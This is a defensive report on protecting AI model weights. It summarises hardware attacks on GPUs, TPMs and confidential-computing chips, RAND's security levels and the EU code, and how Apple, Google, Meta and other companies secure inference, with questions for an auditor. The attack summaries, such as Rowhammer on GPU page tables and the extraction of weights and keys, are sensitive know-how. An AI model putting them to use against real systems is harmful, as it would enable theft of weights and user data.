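AI companies can fix the tokeniser without waiting for a chip maker. The researchers built a version that accesses memory in the same pattern whatever the user writes. It handles Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and running the model still takes most of the time. Because the tokeniser is part of the measured software, users can confirm that a server runs the safer version. But any other program on the server that looks up users' text in a table may leak it in the same way.

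### Attacks on GPU memory

An attacker on a shared GPU may not need control of the host. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a program with no special privileges used Rowhammer to flip bits in the GPU's page tables. These tables determine which memory each program may use, so controlling them gave the program access to all of the GPU's memory.

Researchers at the University of Toronto extracted language-model weights and cryptographic keys. They also changed one instruction in NVIDIA's mathematical library, which cut the accuracy of image and other models from as much as 80% to zero without changing the models' weights. Finally, they used the GPU to take full control of the host.

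These results come from an RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory and no confidential mode. NVIDIA introduced that mode in a later generation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the mode would have stopped the attack. Error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs some flipped bits, was off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out these cards with ECC off by default, probably because ECC can slow the card by up to 10% and uses 6% of its memory.

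The large GPUs that serve frontier models use a different type of memory, HBM. Lin and colleagues didn't test it and knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on the HBM in these GPUs. But they note that NVIDIA's security notice suggests several generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell. They sent NVIDIA their report in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update the notice.

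ECC helps but may not be enough. Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* describes separate work at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech in which stronger hammering could overcome it. Those researchers recommend turning on the IOMMU, which limits the host memory a device can access. But Lin and colleagues took over the host with the IOMMU on, by corrupting data that NVIDIA's driver let the GPU change. A provider should therefore use both measures but rely mainly on never sharing a GPU between its own models and a stranger's programs.

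### Firmware TPMs

A TPM's record is trustworthy only if the TPM's keys are stored securely. On many AMD machines, the TPM is firmware inside the security processor. In 2023, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin extracted the secrets of firmware TPMs on Zen 2 and Zen 3 chips by disturbing the processor's power supply. The attack, called faulTPM, took a few hours of physical access. Someone with those secrets can decrypt a sealed disk key without starting the approved software, and can sign false records as that TPM.

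A separate TPM chip avoids this attack, though an attacker may be able to tap its connection to the processor. For a server in a rented building, the provider should treat the TPM as protection against network intruders, not against technicians.

Old hardware can also have flaws that nobody will fix. The Tom's Hardware article *Just one instruction on AMD's 2015-era CPUs cracks open secret memory areas* describes a flaw in AMD chips from about 2011 to 2015 that exposes the security processor's memory, including firmware TPM code. An attacker must already control the operating system to exploit it. AMD says the chips are out of security support. Few AI providers still serve models on processors this old, but a verifier that accepts any genuine TPM would accept the firmware TPM in one of these chips.

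### What an update can fix

| Flaw | What can fix it | What the verifier should require |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic encryption or missing freshness (all four interposer attacks) | New hardware | A CPU on a list of machines in guarded buildings |
| AMD's start-up and Infinity Fabric flaws | AMD firmware | At least the fixed version |
| StackWarp | AMD microcode | The fixed version, or multithreading off |
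| Skyfall | AMD microcode | At least the fixed version |
| TDXRay | Changes to the software in the VM | An approved image with a safe tokeniser |
| GPUBreach | ECC in part, better protection in hardware | GPUs that the provider doesn't share |

AMD writes firmware fixes and gives them to server makers, who build them into their own BIOS updates. The data centre's operator then has to install the update. AMD (2026) tells customers to ask their server's maker for the right one.

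Months can pass between the report of a flaw and its public disclosure. Schlüter and Shinde reported RMPocalypse in February 2025 and published it that October. Fabricked took about as long, from August 2025 to its disclosure in April 2026, which Tom's Hardware also covered. During each eight-month period, only a small circle knew about the flaw. Another attacker could have found it independently, and customers had no reason to be suspicious.

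Fixes aren't always ready when a flaw becomes public. AMD released microcode for StackWarp in July and October 2025, before the January 2026 disclosure. For Mior, AMD lists firmware dated August 12, 2026, but it planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware only in December, after the researchers went public in mid-November. AMD planned to give them the complete firmware for Skyfall in November.

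For Mior, a grace period would therefore have had to last weeks. Whether a provider can accept that depends on who controls the hypervisor. On rented servers, the cloud company or an intruder in its systems could use the flaw immediately, so the provider should stop sending keys for its most valuable models to unpatched machines. On servers it owns, the provider could allow the grace period while it restricts access to the hypervisor and checks the host's start-up record. In both cases, the provider should ask whether it can install the August firmware without waiting for the server maker.

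A verifier still has some reason to trust AMD's version numbers after these attacks. In Mior, the security processor signs a false measurement but still runs AMD's genuine firmware. AMD also derives its usual signing keys from both a secret and the firmware versions, so old firmware can't sign as a newer version. Version numbers don't help against TEE.fail, which worked on a fully updated machine.

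### Restoring trust after a possible attack

There is no public report of anyone using these attacks on processors or GPUs outside a laboratory. SecurityWeek considers the chance of a real StackWarp attack small, and Sims reports no known use of Rowhammer. But attackers have already used an ordinary flaw in the login check of AMI's BMC firmware. A provider with limited staff should fix flaws like that one first.

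The lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody has used these attacks, because victims might not notice. KU Leuven says Battering RAM can work without leaving a trace, and De Meulemeester and colleagues restored the victim's memory after copying it. Giersfeld and colleagues describe BREAKFAST as hard to detect.

After installing a fix, a provider still has to deal with the damage from earlier attacks. When it learns that an intruder controlled a vulnerable host, it should check the KMS log to see which keys that host received. It should replace those keys and every other secret that was in the host's VMs, such as passwords and the private keys for users' connections. A new data key protects future copies of the model, but the provider has to assume that the intruder already has the current weights.

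If someone may have physically tampered with the server, the provider should remove its CPU from the approved list and have a trusted technician inspect the memory modules and the board. A remote check can't replace this inspection, because a server with an interposer can still produce a valid report. The provider should also ask Intel or AMD to revoke the certificate for any signing key that an attacker may have taken.

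## What security standards ask for and what AI companies disclose

No provider can defend against every attack researchers have demonstrated, so each has to decide how much protection is enough. A common yardstick is the five security levels in RAND's 2024 report on model weights. Each level describes a type of attacker and lists measures that would probably stop it. RAND offers the lists as a rough guide, not a standard for certifying companies.

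| Level | Attacker | Measures that involve hardware identity or attestation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Devices with a root of trust, such as a TPM |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | 256-bit encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a KMS |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies of the weights on dedicated machines, and frequent comparison of their software with a known-good copy |
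| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | Confidential computing, automatic checks before a device may join the network, and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or a device like an HSM that stores and runs the model |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. A company that says only that its servers have TPMs has described a measure from the lowest level.

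RAND also sets deadlines for installing security updates, including those for firmware and microcode. Production systems have 21 days at SL2, and seven days for critical updates at SL3. A machine that misses the deadline loses access. The deadlines help little when the fix comes out late, as with the AMD flaw Mior.

### What SL4 requires of a TEE

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next big step for protecting weights, although it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. SL4 requires it "when available", on three conditions:

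1. The TEE has protections against physical attack.
2. A key that the TEE generates, and that exists only inside it, encrypts the weights.
3. The TEE runs only signed code that someone has specified and audited in advance. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs nothing but the model's response.

RAND noted in 2024 that GPU confidential computing didn't protect against physical attacks. Intel's and AMD's server processors don't protect against them either. A provider using these chips has to rely on the guards that SL4 also requires, who must keep any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval.

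The condition on keys is hard for a large fleet to meet. If 500 servers share one encrypted file, they can't each have generated its key. A KMS inside its own TEE serves the purpose of the condition, but it still sends the data key to other TEEs. On a strict reading, every server would have to encrypt its own copy with its own key, and the provider would first need another protected way to deliver the weights. Anthropic has considered a loader that would run any program signed by its build server. This loader would meet the condition on code only if the engineers' review of each program counts as an audit.

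SL4's limit on outgoing data is probably the hardest measure to combine with a commercial service. RAND suggests that hardware should limit everything leaving a protected site to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 KB per second. At roughly four bytes per token, the site could send about 400 tokens a second, enough for perhaps 10 or 20 people at once. A provider could run many small sites, but a thief could then copy part of the weights from each. RAND reports a heated debate among its experts about whether such limits are effective or practical, and says the right threshold needs more research.

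### SL5 and a device that can't output the weights

At SL5, a provider can keep the weights on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 GB of data may leave per month. This suits training and research. For models that serve users, RAND proposes a new device similar to an HSM. The weights, not just their key, would exist only inside this device. It could run and fine-tune the model, but its hardware would give it no way to output the weights.

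Unlike the device RAND proposed in 2024, a current NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode copies its memory back to the VM on request, so only the software in the VM keeps the weights from leaving. RAND knew of no device like the one it proposed, and concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable.

For SL5, RAND asks for a tamper-proof enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3 has only four levels. SL5 also forbids any way to recover a lost key, which rules out the shared backup of the wrapping key that a provider would otherwise want.

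*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a standard for AI data centres that is meant to be easy to update and to reduce researchers' productivity as little as possible. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 in the United States. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five security levels to the methods behind a model and lists 44 ways to steal those methods. Attestation gives them less protection, because an employee can reveal a training method in a short conversation.

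Some of RAND's later advice is less careful. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a digital-asset security company's claim that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The interposer attacks have disproved this for Intel's enclaves, and under RAND's own conditions for SL4, a buyer has to check physical protection.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to an official requirement. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security chapter covers the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

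Signatories keep a register of all devices and locations that store unreleased weights. They encrypt the weights with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys in a TPM, and decrypt the weights only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. They also use attested TEEs "as appropriate". A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective.

The Code is unusual in naming specific hardware, but it calls for less than RAND does at SL4. It sets no conditions on physical protection or on who audits the code inside the TEE. A TPM also gives the key only limited protection, since it releases the unsealed key to ordinary memory. The words "as appropriate" let a company argue that confidential computing isn't yet practical for its largest models. Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code.

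### How Apple admits a server

Companies rarely say which RAND security level they have reached. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading AI developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 measures. Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate, because no company publicly states its level.

Apple has published the most detail about its servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) describes the system that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Its servers, called nodes, use Apple's own chips. Each chip contains a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that holds the node's keys. A node goes through these steps before it receives any data:

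1. At the factory, Apple makes an inventory of the node's components and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
2. When the node reaches the data centre, several Apple teams check it again, using data from independent sources. An observer from outside Apple monitors the process.
3. Apple issues a certificate for keys that derive from a unique ID in the Secure Enclave.
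4. Users' devices refuse to send data to any node whose certificate they can't validate.

The first two steps check whether someone altered the circuit board during shipping, which attestation can't do. An interposer added in transit would have to get past both the tamper switch and the second inspection. After installation, protection depends on the switch and the building's guards.

The accounting firm EY (2026) examined this process and concluded that Apple's controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. An earlier EY opinion covers an overlapping period that began in July 2024. According to the reports, the controls need approval from several people, and an automated toolkit can process thousands of nodes in one session. A node has to pass five checks before an offline certificate authority signs its certificate. The toolkit also compares the node's measurements with approved values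 in a public log.

EY examined only the process of admitting nodes and gave no opinion on Apple's overall security programme or its AI services. Some nodes are in buildings run by Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and EY didn't assess those companies' guards and locks. Apple reviews the companies' own audit reports once a year. EY intends its opinion only for Apple, members of an Apple research programme and business customers, and tells other readers not to rely on it.

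### How outsiders can check Apple's software

A node can run only the code on a list that Apple has signed for that node, and nobody can add to the list while the node is running. Apple left out remote login, debugging tools and general-purpose logging, so its own engineers can't open a command line on a node even during an outage. The Secure Enclave creates new random keys for the node's data storage at every restart, so anything stored before the restart becomes unreadable.

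Apple records the measurements of each release in a public log from which it can't remove entries unnoticed. A user's device encrypts its request only to nodes whose measurements match a logged release, so an altered version couldn't decrypt the request unless it was logged too.

Apple may publish the software image later than the log entry, but promises to do so within 90 days, or sooner if an update becomes available. Until then, devices may trust software that outsiders haven't been able to inspect, but Apple can't later deny having used it.

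Researchers can run a version of Apple's Private Cloud Compute node software on a Mac and read the code of its boot loader and Secure Enclave firmware. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a detailed security guide and rewards for finding flaws. According to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*, the rewards start at $50,000, and Apple released the source code of the component that creates and checks attestations. Apple publishes source code for only part of the system, so researchers have to reverse-engineer the rest from compiled code.

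In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip. Apple keeps control of the software, and its devices trust only versions that it has approved. The design responds to several weaknesses of ordinary confidential computing:

- Apple treats the host's firmware and operating system as components that outsiders must be able to check, so it doesn't rely on the confidential VM alone to resist a malicious host. Google Cloud says the two companies developed an open-source host stack for this purpose.
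- A ledger that nobody can edit unnoticed lists every machine in the Google part of the fleet. A server in an attacker's laboratory wouldn't be on it.
- For components that could leak user data, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from different vendors. Someone with a stolen Intel key would still have to deceive the other root of trust.
- A separate confidential VM holds the keys and receives no outside input, so a bug in the code that reads users' requests doesn't immediately expose them.

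Apple said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer and update its security guide later in the year, so an auditor should ask which protections are now active. The latest period EY examined ended before the expansion, so its opinion doesn't cover the Google servers.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Google announced a similar system in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes how confidential VMs on AMD processors receive and route requests, while Google's own TPUs run Gemini models. The TPUs are not in a conventional TEE, but Google says its "hardened TPU platform" has comparable properties. Nobody can open a command line on these machines, and their attestation uses factory-installed keys tied to Titan.

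A phone's software contains a Google public key. An internal Google service called Keystore holds the matching private key, and uses it on behalf of a server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that assigns work to Google's machines. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation report. The phone therefore relies on Google to check the report properly, whereas an Apple device compares the server's measurements with a public log.

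This account comes from Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, the public summary of an audit by NCC Group. Ten consultants spent 85 person-days reviewing the architecture and selected components, and another 15 on the summary. Their main findings were:

- Timing differences in the relay that hides users' internet addresses could reveal who sent a request under particular conditions. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google says the traffic of many users makes it harder still.
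- Attackers could block legitimate users from the service by using up their quota or a server's resources.
- The library that sets up encrypted sessions didn't include the full exchange of messages in its checks, which could allow attacks on the protocol. They rated the overall risk low.

NCC Group concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could still get their data, for example by having Borg Prime issue a false token to an altered server. Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable because Google designs the hardware that processes the unencrypted data.

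The audit excluded the AMD confidential-computing platform, which Fabricked, BREAKFAST and Staleus attack, so the report doesn't show whether Google's servers resisted those attacks. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), a review of a different Google product, includes a September 2026 audit of Private AI Compute's server-side memory in its list of related work.

For its first release, Google published hashes of its server programs but not the programs themselves. It planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence and more of the programs, and to pay researchers for finding flaws.

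Private AI Compute uses hardware security that Google has across its data centres. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists Caliptra as part of this hardware, along with Titan, which guards the memory holding a server's start-up code. These components could support strict control over which machines get model weights, but Google doesn't say in its description of Private AI Compute that it uses them this way.

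### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp uses a system called Private Processing to summarise messages without letting Meta read them. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports that 12 weeks of work found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One serious flaw was that a verifier couldn't be sure an attestation report was new. Three medium-severity flaws in key rotation and the servers that issue anonymous credentials could have revealed who a user was.

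Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that several flaws broke the system's privacy model and that Meta has patched them all.

The two audits covered different components, and Meta's took place before launch, which is the best time to find flaws, so the 28 findings don't show that Meta's system is worse than Google's. The findings are more useful as a warning about similar new systems that nobody outside the company has examined.

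### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have written more directly about weights, but their descriptions of what they actually use mostly concern people, software and networks.

In June 2024, OpenAI described its research clusters, which ran on Microsoft's Azure. Access to storage that held model weights needed approval from several people and expired after a set time. The clusters could connect only to approved internet addresses, and a KMS held passwords and other secrets. An outside consultancy had tested the environment by trying to break in, but OpenAI didn't name the consultancy or publish the findings. These measures cover research and training, which Apple's, Google's and Meta's privacy systems don't. OpenAI didn't mention TPMs, HSMs, secure boot, attestation or device fingerprints. Separately that year, it discussed encrypted weights and GPU attestation as goals for the industry.

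OpenAI promises "hardware-backed security" for data centres in partner countries, which could mean anything from a TPM that seals a disk key to full attestation of every GPU. It says nobody will get access to its models without its approval, but a company can approve every user account and still not know whether a technician in a partner's building has opened a server. OpenAI also says it will assess the risk of each new model before deploying it, since some may be too dangerous for certain locations.

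When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its safety policy's ASL-3 security standard, which aims to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing weights. It reported more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for access to weights, a list of permitted programs on staff computers, and preliminary limits on outgoing data. By contrast, the attested loader that Anthropic designed with Pattern Labs is a reference design, and Anthropic was exploring its own variant. In February 2026, Anthropic revised the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, so a security measure in the policy may be a recommendation rather than something Anthropic plans to do.

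### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, from February 2025, states that the machines Amazon already uses for training and inference, with either GPUs or its own Trainium chips, run on the Nitro system.

Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, bases a model's security on how dangerous the model is. High-risk models get protection against most criminal groups and insiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. Microsoft expected that the most dangerous future models would probably need tamper-resistant workstations for developers and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, but it didn't say it had taken these measures. Azure's key release and confidential VMs are products for customers and don't show how Microsoft protects its own models.

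| Company | Described as in use | Planned, proposed or expected | Mainly covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Hardware inspection, secure boot, public software log | Full protections on Google's servers, due in 2026 | Inference, user data |
| Google | AMD TEEs, hardened TPUs, Titan keys | Outside inspection of attestation evidence | Inference, user data |
| Meta | TEEs for WhatsApp messages | | Inference, user data |
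| OpenAI | KMS, approval by several people, network limits | GPU attestation, weights encrypted to each GPU | Research and training, weights |
| Anthropic | Approval by two people, early limits on outgoing data | Attested loader | Weights |
| Amazon | Nitro servers | | Training and inference |
| Microsoft | Security that depends on a model's risk | Tamper-resistant workstations, physical bandwidth limits | Weights |

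### How far privacy systems protect weights

Apple, Google and Meta built their systems to protect users' data, but some of the same measures would hinder theft of model weights. Without remote login, a rogue administrator can't simply copy the model's files from a node, and secure boot blocks a program written to copy them.

In these systems, the user's device refuses to send requests to an unapproved server, but it doesn't control where the company sends the model weights. An internal file server could still send them to an unapproved machine. To prevent this, the company needs a key management service (KMS) that releases the key that decrypts the weights only after attestation. Apple says it protects the integrity of its model files. This protection reveals changes to the files but doesn't prevent anyone from reading them.

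Apple's defence against targeted attacks shows the difference. A device encrypts each request to only a few nodes, and an outside relay hides the user's internet address from the system that chooses them. Suppose there are 5,000 nodes and each request goes to 25 of them. An intruder who controls one node can decrypt about

25 / 5,000 = 0.5%

of requests, and can't choose whose. This greatly limits the damage to users. A weight thief doesn't need a particular node, because many nodes hold the same model and breaking into one of them, or the few that share a copy, is enough. Adding more nodes improves users' privacy but gives the thief more targets.

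These systems also cover only inference. Google, for instance, trains Gemini and serves it to other customers on machines outside Private AI Compute, so a thief could look for a less protected copy on those machines.

### Ten questions for an auditor

An auditor should ask to see each control block something, since a diagram or a successful login shows only that the system works for approved users. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen servers and finds none unregistered, the true rate could still be about 1%, which is 100 servers in a fleet of 10,000, and a thief needs only one. Where possible, the auditor should have software compare the full register with every machine on the network, and use the sample to check that the register matches the physical hardware.

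| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines may receive weights, and who can add one? | A register of TPM, CPU and GPU keys, compared with randomly chosen racks, and approvals for recent repairs | A list of serial numbers or internet addresses |
| Does the KMS refuse bad attestation reports? | A live test with an old report, a GPU report from another server and a machine in debug mode | A demonstration in which every machine passes |
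| Which firmware does the start-up record cover? | A list of every component with firmware, including the BMC, that states what measures each one | "Secure boot is on" |
| How quickly do old versions stop working? | For the last three security fixes, the dates of release, installation and removal of the old reference values | A patching policy without dates, or old values kept indefinitely for rollback |
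| Can one person change the release policy or approve a new loader? | A failed attempt by a single administrator, and the alert it caused | A cloud administrator who can edit the policy alone |
| Does every key release match a server that was supposed to start? | A month of KMS logs matched with the scheduler's records | Logs that the KMS administrators can edit |
| Where do unencrypted weights exist? | An inventory that includes checkpoints and research copies, and the auditor's own search of storage | An answer that covers only inference |
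| Who can open a server, and what would they gain? | Access records, an inspection of memory slots, and audits of the companies that run the buildings | "The TEE protects us from physical attacks" |
| Can outsiders connect the running software to code that someone has examined? | A reproducible build or published image whose measurement matches a live report | A published hash with nothing to compare it with |
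| What did earlier audits leave out, and what remains unfixed? | The full reports, their exclusions, and retests of serious findings | A certificate or a one-page summary |
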